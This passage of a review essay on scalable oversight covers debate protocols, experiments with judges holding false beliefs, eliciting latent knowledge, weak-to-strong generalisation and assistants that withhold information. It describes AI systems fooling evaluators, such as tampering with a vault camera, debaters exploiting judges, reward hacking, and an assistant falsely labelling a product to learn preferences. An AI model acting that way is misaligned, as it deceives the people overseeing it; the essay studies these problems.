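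Spot checks don't help the judge much. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and at most one flaw. The judge checks ten steps at random and finds nothing wrong. That result is certain if the argument is sound and 99% likely if it is flawed, so it is hardly any evidence that the argument is sound.

| Judge's belief that the argument is sound, before checking | After checking ten steps |
|---|---|
| 30% | 30.2% |
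| 50% | 50.3% |
| 80% | 80.2% |

The verdict therefore depends almost entirely on what the judge believed beforehand, just as the rating of a silent installation log depended on how suspicious the evaluator was. Distrusting every long argument would not solve this, because honest ones can be equally fragile. Barnes and Christiano started writing out two honest arguments, and each had about 30 claims before it was half finished. To favour the honest side on the final claims, the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident, which they think is probably unreasonable. They also point out that experts can be justifiably confident in an answer without being able to write out an argument for it that a layperson could check.

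### Human judgement as an oracle

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) design debates that an honest side with limited computing power can win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. They represent human judgement as an oracle, a black box that takes a question and returns yes or no. They define the correct answer to a larger problem as what a fixed procedure would output if it could consult the oracle whenever needed.

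In one version of debate, Alice writes out the whole procedure and Bob points to a step he says is wrong. The judge checks only that step. If Alice lies, Bob can find the error by repeating her work, so he never has to solve an intractable problem. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is.

This definition of correctness cannot represent a mistaken judge. If the oracle returns yes when asked whether 91 is prime, then the correct number of primes up to 100 is 26. The debaters can also consult the oracle, so in practice they must predict what people will say.

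Another version lets the oracle answer at random, to reflect disagreement among people. In one example, Alice reviews studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out one that she considers flawed. She must estimate what proportion of people would agree, such as three quarters. If Bob objects, human raters examine the study, and Alice wins if the proportion who agree is close enough to her estimate. Whether the study is flawed affects the result only through the raters' beliefs.

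This version requires the procedure to be K-Lipschitz, meaning that if no answer's probability changes by more than some amount, the probability of the final result changes by at most K times that amount. With K = 2, a bias of one percentage point on every question shifts the final probability by at most two points. The condition gives little protection against a large error on one question. If people should say yes 5% of the time but say it 95% of the time, the limit becomes 180 points, which is more than any probability can change.

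The fixed number of human judgements can also be very large. With the constants in the written protocol and K = 1, the judge needs about 20 million samples to settle one dispute, although Brown-Cohen and colleagues use different constants in a version of the proof that they checked by computer. They leave open what happens if the oracle is wrong on some questions. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops efficient protocols with a single system and no opponent, but these also assume access to an oracle.

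### Probabilities for each subclaim

Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscation by making Alice write out her whole argument, which may be too long to be practical. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to debates that explore only one path. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true, and no longer has to find the flaw. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. If she is right about the direction, she gains the size of his error. Otherwise she loses that amount. The debate continues with that subclaim, and in the last round human judgement settles who was right.

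Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime because none of ten ranges contains its smaller factor. Bob knows that exactly one subclaim is false and considers each equally likely to be the false one, so he gives each a probability of 0.9 and the conclusion a probability of 0. In the older game, he would have had to pick the false subclaim, with a one in ten chance of being right. Now Alice has to find a mistake in his estimates. If she picks a subclaim at random and says that 0.9 is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once, so on average she gains nothing.

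Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob can keep her from gaining much by giving false answers. Bob needs more computing power than Alice, and the gap grows quickly with the number of subclaims per round. For ten subclaims, the bound includes a factor of about a billion. The proof constructs Bob with a procedure that nobody can run, because it requires the true answers, so training would have to find him some other way.

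Bob can also use his estimates against an honest Alice. If all ten subclaims are true and the conclusion needs every one of them, he can again give each a probability of 0.9 and say that exactly one is false. He then denies a true conclusion while being off by only 0.1 on each subclaim. To limit this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require arguments to be stable:

chance that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × largest chance that any one subclaim is wrong

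An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims has ρ = 10. If a conclusion depends on what most studies of a drug found, and two thirds of them found that it works, then ρ = 4. If each study had a 5% chance of being wrong, the majority would change with a probability of at most 4 × 5% = 20%. With five levels of subclaims, an honest Alice is guaranteed a reward of about 1 in 4,000 when ρ = 4 and 1 in a million when ρ = 10. Stability therefore determines how strongly training rewards honesty. If an argument is too unstable, Alice may lose even though she is right, but a false argument doesn't win on average.

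The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem that came from an earlier definition of stability. The new definition limits errors in Bob's estimates, but not the damage from a judge's false belief. A conclusion that depends on only one subclaim has ρ = 1, because it is exactly as uncertain as that subclaim. If the judge is wrong about the subclaim, the conclusion is wrong too. The largest reward comes from the final round, where human judgement decides, so Bob does best by predicting the judge's answer, even when he knows it is false.

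### Allowing for unknown errors

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) tries to account for false beliefs that people share. If people are wrong about one question, the debate has to rely on other questions. Irving assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions and that nobody knows which ones. He then lets one debater, Bob, rewrite the judge's answers to any questions he chooses, up to that fraction. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the other debater, Alice, wins only if her argument would survive any set of errors of that size.

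Suppose ε is 1% and the questions are whether each number from 1 to 100 is prime. Bob can change one answer, so Alice can never defend an exact count. She can still defend the claim that there are at least 20 primes, because Bob can only reduce the judge's mistaken count from 26 to 25.

The protection depends on which questions count towards ε. If ε is measured over the numbers up to a million, Bob can rewrite 10,000 answers, including every answer up to 100, and Alice can no longer defend even the weaker claim. A reader of the post raised this objection using the example of questions about whether computer programs ever stop running. If ε is measured over the questions people normally face, debaters may steer towards strange questions that people usually get wrong. Developers can instead record the questions on which debates end, but they still have to assume an error rate for those.

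The researcher Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure ε when there is often no correct answer to compare with. Irving replied that, for some questions, larger teams with more expertise and time could give better answers. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stops making useful progress, then reduce it slightly. He accepts that this isn't a great option. Adjusting ε this way would show how much error the system can allow for while remaining useful, but not how often people are wrong.

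### What a safety case would need from people

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, outlines one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company. Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone could make a strong version of the argument yet.

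The sketch compares debate with a process that would take far more computation, exploring every argument and counterargument and asking a simulated human judge about each final claim. A developer would have to show that debate reaches nearly the same answers and that those answers are mostly true. This requires limits on the simulated judge's systematic errors about what people would say, and on people's own systematic errors about reality, which even a perfect simulation would reproduce.

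Buhl and colleagues suggest using trial debates to test how reliably people judge. In mathematics, developers could compare verdicts with known answers, but good results there might not carry over to other subjects. In those subjects, developers could look for known biases but might miss unknown ones. Nobody yet knows how low the error would have to be. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to establish. They suggest giving judges better tools, choosing judges better, and adding rules that block claims people tend to misjudge.

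They also limit the system to uses where it answers no questions about values and a few mistakes cannot cause serious harm. Because a system might deliberately err where judges can't catch it, they assume that every remaining error is as harmful as possible. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more generally for justifying systems after development, whereas established safety-critical industries consider hazards throughout a system's life.

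Judges may also miss an error that no single claim contains. For example, Alice could use a word in one sense in one subclaim and in a different sense in another. If people check only the final claims, each may look correct even though the argument is invalid. Barnes and Christiano addressed this with cross-examination, in which a debater questions a saved copy of the opponent. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument the debate went on to examine. The later prover-estimator debate doesn't include cross-examination.

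Evidence that looks independent can cause similar trouble. Bowkis and colleagues warn that debate may fail because it has no good way to combine correlated evidence. Suppose eleven studies each have a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that most of them are wrong is about 0.03%. If they all rely on the same data and are right or wrong together, that chance is 10%. A judge who checks one study won't learn whether the errors are independent.

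## Experiments with debate judges who hold wrong beliefs

Debate relies on judges who change their minds when an argument warrants it. A judge may start with the wrong answer because they lack a fact, which a debater can supply by quoting it, or because they hold a false belief, which they must also be willing to give up. The early experiments tested only judges who lacked a fact.

### Judges who had not read the text

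In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a long text wrote one argument for a correct answer and one for an incorrect answer. Judges who had not read the whole text did no better with the arguments than without them. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) found that adding a round of counter-arguments made no difference either.

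Later studies had more success by giving only the debaters access to the text. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is correct half the time. Judges were more accurate after debates. More skilled debaters seemed to widen the gap, because they helped judges in debates but misled them more as single advisers. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used science-fiction stories and found that people judged better than language models in every format.

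Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used models as judges and added mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. Debate beat the single adviser on every task when the adviser was randomly assigned a side. Such an adviser is easy to beat, because advice that is wrong half the time can leave a judge worse off than no advice. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, point out that when the debaters had no text hidden from the judge, the judges in Kenton and colleagues' study often did about as well alone.

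Judges have no opinion about a story they haven't read. These experiments therefore show that people can use quotations to fill a gap in their knowledge, but not whether people will drop a belief they already hold.

### Judges chosen for their views on COVID-19

Human judges of hidden-text debates have reached up to 88% accuracy, according to *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025). Rahman and colleagues wanted to test judges with stronger prior beliefs, so they surveyed 650 people in the United States and selected 34 with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work.

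The judges assessed claims such as that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. They answered true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then questioned either two copies of GPT-4o, which argued opposite sides for three rounds, or one copy, which argued for a randomly chosen side. Afterwards, they answered again. The models could cite both reliable and unreliable web pages, but the judges could not read these pages. Over 448 sessions of each kind, the judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single copy.

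The sceptics' first answers were right about 61% of the time, only slightly less often than the mainstream group's, at 64%. Someone who trusts masks, for example, may wrongly reject the claim about cloth ones. We therefore have to sort the sessions by the judge's first answer to see how debate affects mistaken judges. We calculated the percentages below from the figures that Rahman and colleagues report.

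| General view | First answer to the claim | Right after debate | Right after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Right | 87% | 64% |
| Mainstream | Wrong | 43% | 42% |
| Sceptical | Right | 83% | 75% |
| Sceptical | Wrong | 46% | 49% |
| All | Right | 85% | 69% |
| All | Wrong | 45% | 46% |

Debate's advantage came entirely from judges who were right at the start. Judges who started out wrong corrected themselves slightly less than half the time in both formats.

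Stubbornness doesn't explain this, because about 60% of the judges whom an adviser contradicted switched sides, although Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement often triggered resistance. Mistaken judges ended up with the right answer 75% of the time when an adviser correctly contradicted them, but judges who were right gave up the right answer 51% of the time when an adviser wrongly contradicted them. In a debate, a second model can answer a misleading argument, which protects judges who are right, but it also gives mistaken judges new reasons to keep their answer.

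Differences between the judges weaken the comparison between formats. All 68 judges worked with the single adviser first, and the researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges therefore had more practice and may have been better at weighing arguments. They probably didn't know much more about COVID-19, since their first answers were only slightly more accurate than those in the adviser sessions.

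### Confidence and firmly held mistakes

Rahman and colleagues measured calibration, or how well confidence matches accuracy, with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's stated probability of being right and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower is better, and a judge who always said 50% would score 0.25. Debate improved the score from 0.272 to 0.231, while the single adviser worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335. Judges who had heard only one side would therefore have scored better by saying 50% every time.

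Confidence also gives the study's best indication of whether a judge was guessing or held a real conviction.

| Confidence in a wrong first answer | Corrected after debate | Corrected after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Low (0–40) | 61.5% | 53.6% |
| Moderate (40–70) | 50.0% | 46.5% |
| Strong (70–100) | 33.3% | 41.9% |

None of the differences between the two formats is statistically significant. Still, the first column fits the distinction between missing facts and false beliefs, because debate corrected most of the near-guesses but only a third of the confident mistakes.

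### Mistakes about unfamiliar technology

Carro and colleagues tested people with a stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5, and had each participant judge only one debate. They wrote pairs of statements about ten technologies that few people know well. In one example, participants first said whether they thought humans had built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. They then chose between two statements about US policy in the 1970s: the government banned supersonic passenger flights, or it funded research into them and concluded they weren't viable. People who think such aircraft don't exist will tend to choose the second statement, which is false.

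| General belief | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 61.7% → 70.2% | 60.4% → 58.3% |
| Wrong | 20.0% → 44.4% | 37.5% → 34.4% |
| All | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

Only the overall gain from debate is statistically significant (p = 0.028). The people who read debates also happened to start 10 points lower than those who had an adviser, so they had more room to improve.

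When people are sorted by their first choice of statement, the results show the same pattern as in the COVID-19 study. Of the 54 people who chose the false statement before the debate, 19 switched to the true one (35%), while only 4 of the 38 who chose the true statement switched to the false one (11%). With a single adviser, 16 of the 39 who began with the false statement switched (41%), as did 18 of the 41 who began with the true one (44%). If people had just guessed again, those who began right would have switched about as often as those who began wrong, which happened with the single adviser but not with debate.

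The single adviser also raised people's average confidence by 16 points without making them more accurate, while debate raised confidence by 10 points. In data pooled from Carro and colleagues' experiments, people who were at least 85% confident after reading a debate were right 75% of the time.

These false beliefs were mostly weak. Average confidence before the debate was 58 out of 100, and the researchers had chosen topics on which they expected people to have no firm views. The study therefore tests judges who lacked information more than judges who held firm beliefs, although the judges could rely only on what the debaters told them. No expert checked the statements. One of the general statements classed as true is that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs, which an informed person could dispute, depending on what counts as an organ.

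Neither study had a group that received the relevant facts without the arguments, so we can't tell how much the exchange between debaters contributed. Carro and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Shi and others that made a similar comparison on controversial issues. In that study, a debate between several AI personas shifted people's beliefs no more than conventional search results did.

### Judges who share a mistake

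After debate, people with the wrong general belief still chose the false statement 56% of the time. If every judge had shared that belief, the debater defending the false statement would have won most of the time, and training on the verdicts would have rewarded that debater. The group had only 45 people, so the true figure could easily be below 50%. But in the COVID-19 study, the false side also won most (55%) of the debates in which the judge began with the wrong answer.

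To test majority votes, Carro and colleagues put people who had read the same debate into groups of three and counted the majority's choice. Debate raised accuracy from 67% to 83% in groups where most members had the right general belief, and from 19% to 42% in groups where most had the wrong one, so the latter still chose the false statement more often than the true one. In a separate experiment, people read a debate and then discussed it with one another. Accuracy barely changed, from 63% before the discussion to 62% after, but average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

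### Model judges with assigned beliefs

Both studies also used models as judges. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the demographic details and COVID-19 views of their participants so that it would imitate people with particular beliefs. These judges were right in 77.3% of debates, or 78.5% when the debaters also knew the judge's profile. The human judges were right in 70.1%, and GPT-4o without a profile in 69.8%.

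With a single adviser, the profiles raised the model's agreement with the people it was meant to imitate from 52% to 65%. In debates, the model agreed with them 66% of the time with a profile and 68% without one, so the profiles didn't help. Two judges with accuracies of 70% and 77% would agree about 61% of the time even if their mistakes were unrelated. A model with a sceptic's profile is therefore a poor substitute for a sceptic in judging debates, and its higher accuracy is little evidence that debate overcomes people's false beliefs.

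Carro and colleagues instructed models to hold the right or the wrong general belief about each technology. The table shows how debate affected the models given the wrong belief.

| Model told to hold the wrong general belief | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.7% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.1% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5% | 20.2% |

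By contrast, a single adviser raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 11% to 21% when the model had the wrong belief, but lowered it from 92% to 75% when the model had the right one. The model tended to follow the adviser when it heard only one side. After a debate, it moved further towards its assigned belief, possibly because one of the debaters had argued for that belief.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when the judge has to revise a belief. The judge models had probably learned the right answers in training, since all four scored at least 84% before any debate when they had no assigned beliefs. But the judges had instructions both to answer from the assigned perspective and to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A model that keeps the wrong answer may just be giving more weight to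 the first instruction.

Other experiments vary how well the model judge can reason. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests the hypothesis that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The results are consistent with this, but in one test the critic and judge shared a base model, which limited the difference in skill between them.

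*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tested a judge that could not reason step by step and had to answer in fewer than fifty words. As training went on, its verdicts stayed most reliable when it saw a proposed solution, a critique and a reply, less reliable without the reply, and least reliable with the solution alone. Preliminary experiments with a stronger judge found no benefit from adding the reply. The restricted judge lacked the ability to check a solution, so the experiment provides little evidence about judges who could follow the argument but already believe something false.

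### Debaters that have not learned to exploit the judge

In both studies of people's prior beliefs, the researchers told general-purpose models to win the debate but did not train them against these judges. In Carro and colleagues' study, the debaters didn't know what the judge believed. The results therefore show how judges do against ordinary opponents, whereas the theory has to cover opponents that look for the judge's false beliefs and steer the debate towards them. Carro and colleagues acknowledge this limit and cite 2026 research in which models trained through debate became more accurate at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge.

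Experiments with untrained debaters may also understate how persuasive lies can be. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found the effect its title describes, but it used subjective questions and so did not measure accuracy. If the same holds for facts, a model defending a false statement argues at a disadvantage, and this explains some of the improvement in people's verdicts. Training debaters to win whichever side they argue could remove that disadvantage.

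## Remedies that change what the evaluator knows

In debate, the judge has to work out which side is right. Other remedies give evaluators more information, ask them only about cases they already understand, or leave their mistakes in the data and hope the learner won't copy them. Lang and Forré describe these approaches in a common framework, which makes it easier to see what each one assumes about people's beliefs.

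### What each remedy assumes

The framework breaks behaviour down into features, such as how fast a program runs and how many security holes it has:

return = sum of (strength of each feature × value of that feature)

Evaluators use the same formula, but with the strengths they believe are there. If each unit of speed adds 4 to the return and each hole subtracts 6, a program with a speed of 5 and three holes has a return of 5 × 4 − 3 × 6 = 2. An evaluator who misses the holes rates it at 20.

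The learner is a capable AI model with features of its own, and Lang and Forré assume that each human feature is a weighted sum of these. In all the approaches below, the learner attributes ratings to the features it detects itself, so it has no separate account of what the evaluator believed.

| Approach | What evaluators judge | Assumption about their beliefs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted evaluation | Any behaviour, with an AI system's help | The help makes their beliefs correct | The help is wrong or incomplete, or people misunderstand it |
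| Easy-to-hard generalisation | Only behaviour they understand | Their beliefs about these cases are correct | The easy cases don't settle what matters in the hard ones |
| Ordinary reward modelling | Any behaviour, without help | Their beliefs are correct | The learner rewards whatever looks good |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | Any behaviour, without help | Their beliefs may be wrong, but the learner's inductive biases will make up for it | The learner copies their mistakes |

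Lang and Forré give an exact condition for easy-to-hard generalisation. The ratings determine the value of every trajectory if each trajectory's feature strengths are a weighted sum of the feature strengths in the cases people understand. Suppose evaluators understand two short programs, both with a speed of 1. One has no holes and is worth 4, and the other has one hole and is worth −2. The longer program above has the combined features of two copies of the safe program and three of the unsafe one, so the learner can calculate its value as 2 × 4 + 3 × (−2) = 2. If neither short program had a hole, any value assigned to holes would fit the ratings.

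This condition applies to the learner's features, which may draw finer distinctions than the evaluator's. If the learner represents obvious holes and subtle holes separately, and the short programs contain only obvious ones, the ratings don't determine how heavily the learner should penalize subtle ones. Evaluators can therefore judge every training case correctly and still not teach the learner what they want.

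### Critiques written by models

A model can help evaluators by listing the flaws in the work they are judging. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2023) describes early experiments with AI assistants for human graders as promising, citing 2022 work by Bowman and others and by Saunders and others. In the debate-training experiments, critiques also made a model judge's verdicts more reliable, though this is only indirect evidence about people.

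A critique makes an evaluator's beliefs more accurate, but not necessarily correct. Suppose 30 programs out of 100 have a serious flaw. A critic reports 80% of the flaws and raises a false alarm for 20% of the sound programs. An evaluator who can't check the critic's claims should put the chance of a flaw at 63% after a warning and 10% without one.

If training then rewards programs whose flaws escape the critic, these figures go out of date. If the critic came to catch only 10% of flaws, a program without a warning would have a 33% chance of being flawed, but an evaluator relying on past experience would still estimate that chance at 10%. The lack of a warning would then mislead the evaluator much as the silent installation log does.

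The critic also needs training. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes proposals in which assistants learn from feedback from people who may have assistants of their own. If those people reward critiques that merely sound convincing, the assumption that evaluators have correct beliefs fails in the critic's training too.

### The diamond in the vault

Evaluators would need less help if they could ask the system what was happening. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which introduced the problem of getting a system to report what it knows, describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, then carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might make the camera show a diamond that a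 thief has already taken.

The system needs some internal representation of the tampering to predict that video. Christiano, Cotra and Xu consider adding a reporter, a component that uses the system's internal state to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. If the reporter answered honestly, evaluators could reject the plan without understanding how the tampering worked.

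People can't label the hard cases reliably, so developers would train the reporter on easy ones. They could have a weak AI system run the vault, since people would notice any tampering it attempted. At least two kinds of reporter would give the right answers in training:

- A direct translator converts the system's internal state into human terms. If the system represents what is at every point in space, for example, the translator finds the diamond's position and reports whether that is inside the vault.
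- A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, and gives that as its answer.

| Situation | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|
| Easy case, diamond safe | Yes | Yes |
| Easy case, obvious theft | No | No |
| Hard case, theft hidden by tampering | No | Yes |

In the easy cases, "the diamond is there" and "a person would think so" are either both true or both false. No weighted sum of such cases can separate them, so the training data don't meet Lang and Forré's condition. Labelling mistakes make this worse. If people mislabel 100 of 10,000 cases, a direct translator disagrees with those 100 labels, while a perfect human simulator matches them all and so fits the data better.

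Christiano, Cotra and Xu think it sensible to install more cameras, which would make tampering harder. They don't want to rely on this, because a more capable system might defeat the extra cameras too, and because they would rather the system didn't search for plans that fool its owners in the first place.

Developers could also try to penalise human simulation directly. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, since a human simulator says "yes" to every video that shows a diamond. But a reporter can vary its answers without being honest. Suppose the camera shows a diamond in 1,000 videos, 50 of them because of tampering, and a person would put the chance of tampering at 5% for each. An honest reporter says "no" to those 50. Another reporter could say "no" to 50 videos that it picks effectively at random, using arbitrary details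 of the system's internal state. Its answers vary just as much, but on average only two or three of its 50 warnings are correct.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a more general limit in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. A training strategy that depends only on an agent's behaviour can't guarantee an honest agent, meaning one that accurately reports its beliefs, even when all the feedback is correct. The theorem covers strategies that don't favour one agent over another when both perform optimally under every change to their environment. Such a strategy may produce an agent that simulates the evaluation.

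In one of Friedl and colleagues' examples, an AI system answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rain and wind. The developers have no record of sunshine, so they can't reward answers about sunshine for being true. In another example, a drone streams its laser scans to a person who can't interpret them. The person already has all the drone's data, so sending more would not help.

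This theorem resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's result that behaviour alone does not reveal a person's values, and it has a similar limitation. It rules out a guarantee but leaves open how often ordinary training would produce an honest agent. It also does not rule out methods that examine what happens inside a model. According to *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2023), research on the problem aims to find patterns in a model's activations, its internal numerical states, that reliably indicate the truth. Researchers who use human labels to find such a pattern still have to rule out patterns that track what people would believe, since both fit the easy cases.

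### Strong models that learn from weaker ones

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested whether a learner can do better than its labels, with a small model in place of the human evaluator. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, then trained a larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct answers. Their main measure is the share of the performance gap that the larger model recovers:

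gap recovered = (trained on weak labels − weak model) / (trained on correct answers − weak model)

Suppose a weak model is right 60% of the time. If the larger model is right 75% of the time when trained on the weak model's labels and 90% when trained on correct ones, it has recovered half the gap between 60% and 90%.

On 22 language benchmarks, models from the GPT-4 family, now several generations old, often recovered about half. The strongest learner recovered only about 25% when trained by the weakest supervisor. Adding a term to the training objective that rewards a model for being confident in its own answers, even when the labels disagree, raised this to nearly 80%. When the task was to predict people's preferences between ChatGPT answers, models usually recovered about 10% and almost never more than 20%. This result is the most discouraging for value learning because the task is the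 closest to reward modelling from human feedback.

In many cases, the larger models agreed with their supervisor more often than the supervisor was right, so they must have copied some of its errors. When the gap in size was large, accuracy often rose at first and then fell as training continued. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, plain training on weak labels should lead to perfect imitation and recover none of the performance gap. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a theoretical analysis, also warns against training for too long. It finds that the weak model must be accurate and well calibrated, a condition that evaluators with confident false beliefs don't meet.

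Larger learners copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, but Burns and colleagues give two reasons why this might not hold when the evaluator is human. Future models will probably represent human behaviour in detail, which would make human mistakes easier to copy than a small model's. The models in the experiments had also learned from text containing human-level answers to tasks like the ones tested, so the right answers may have been unusually easy to bring out.

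The extra confidence term is also harder to justify when the labels express people's values. On a benchmark, researchers can check whether the model was right to disagree with a label. When a model disagrees with someone's preference, the person may have misunderstood the behaviour, and making the model more confident helps. But the person may instead want something the model has failed to learn, and then more confidence does harm.

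### Training people to fit the formula

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* tests ways to make people's choices follow the formula the learner already assumes. Participants first learned the rules and rewards of a delivery game, then compared pairs of short routes. In separate experiments, the researchers showed them each route's score under that formula, trained them to calculate it, or only reworded the question.

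The targets were partial return (the rewards within the clip) and regret (how far the decisions in it fall short of the best ones). In a version of the game with random tunnels, the researchers replaced partial return with the change in expected return.

| Intervention | Target formula | People (intervention / control) | Did answers move towards the formula? | Did the learned reward improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
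| Scores on screen | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Scores on screen | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Training, same game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No, it got worse |
| Training, same game | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | No | Yes |
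| New question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Slightly (p < 0.05) | Yes |
| New question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Not significantly | Yes |
| New question, random tunnels | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | Not significantly | Yes |
| New question, random tunnels | Regret | 10 / 10 | Not significantly | Mixed |

These results are less certain than the p-values suggest. The tests compare individual answers, and each person gave up to 50, so a few unusual people in a group of nine or ten could have a large effect. The researchers judged the last column from graphs, without a statistical test.

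The researchers think that training for regret didn't carry over to the new game because calculating it tired people out. Participants trained for partial return said it was easier to stay focused and follow the formula. Regret also had less room for improvement, since even untrained people's answers fitted it better than trained people's answers fitted partial return.

Training people to judge by partial return might make some false beliefs harmless, though none of this training corrects them. People who count only what happens in a clip don't need to forecast what follows it, so a bad forecast can't affect their answers. People who judge by regret need to know the best possible course of action, so false beliefs about it can still affect theirs. The study didn't test this, because its participants had all learned how the game worked.

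### Informing evaluators and steering them

The scores on screen had an effect even though nobody told participants to use them. The researchers could calculate these scores only because they had written the game's rewards. In ordinary reward modelling, the developer is trying to find out what the rewards are, so any score shown would be the developer's estimate. If evaluators followed it, their answers would reflect that estimate, and the developer might mistake this for independent confirmation.

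Showing people how a robot's sensors work is different, because the information could support either answer and people can compare it with what they see. Showing only the robot's failures would steer them, even if every video was genuine. Like the crash video in Dandekar and colleagues' study, it might change people's values as well as their beliefs.

Rewording the question falls somewhere in between. "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" is a narrower question than "Which path do you prefer?", so someone answering it may choose a clip that ends just before a crash. That does no harm if the learner treats the answer as a judgement about the clip alone, but it is badly misleading if the learner treats it as approval of the driving. Developers may also misjudge the effect of a question. In the game with random tunnels, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to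 encourage people to consider the change in expected return, but the only significant shift was towards regret.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* says its interventions don't change people's underlying values. Its experiments can't test this, because the researchers gave participants the values to use. The paper also cites research by Treiman and others, who found that people often change their answers when they think those answers will train an AI system, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it a norm. So simply telling people what their ratings are for can change the ratings.

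### Assistants that choose what people see

An assistant that wants exactly what its user wants may still have reason to hide information. Emmons and colleagues say that an assistant interferes with observations when it gives the person less information than an otherwise equivalent action would have given. In one of their examples, a person asks for a list of available CUDA versions and picks one to install. The assistant knows which versions are compatible with the person's other software. It can't tell the person this, but it can remove versions from the list, and its best action is to remove the incompatible ones. If two of six versions are compatible, this raises the chance that a random choice will work from one in three to 100%.

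Whether this misinforms the person depends on what they know about the assistant. Someone who takes the list at face value makes the right choice but wrongly believes that the other four versions are unavailable. Someone who knows the assistant's rule learns which versions are compatible, which the full list would not have shown them. Emmons and colleagues prove that if we take into account what a person can infer from knowing the assistant's whole policy, at least one best pair of strategies for the person and the assistant involves no interference. The result requires the person to interpret the assistant's behaviour correctly and respond in the best way.

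The assistant may also hide things to find out what the person wants. In another example, a person cares a lot whether a computer is built for graphics processors or ordinary ones, and a little about which of two makes of ordinary processor it has. Only ordinary computers are available. The assistant can learn the stronger preference, which will matter in later decisions, by labelling one of them as a graphics machine.

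The trick works only if the person thinks the label might be true. Suppose she would gain 10 from a real graphics machine but lose 1 by getting the wrong make of ordinary processor. She picks the machine labelled as a graphics one if she thinks the label has more than a 1 in 11 chance of being true. If she knew that such labels were always false, she would choose by make, and the assistant would learn nothing about her stronger preference.

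Letting the two communicate freely removes both reasons for interfering, provided the person responds sensibly to what they learn. Emmons and colleagues expect interference to still matter in practice, because messages take time to read and people sometimes misunderstand them.

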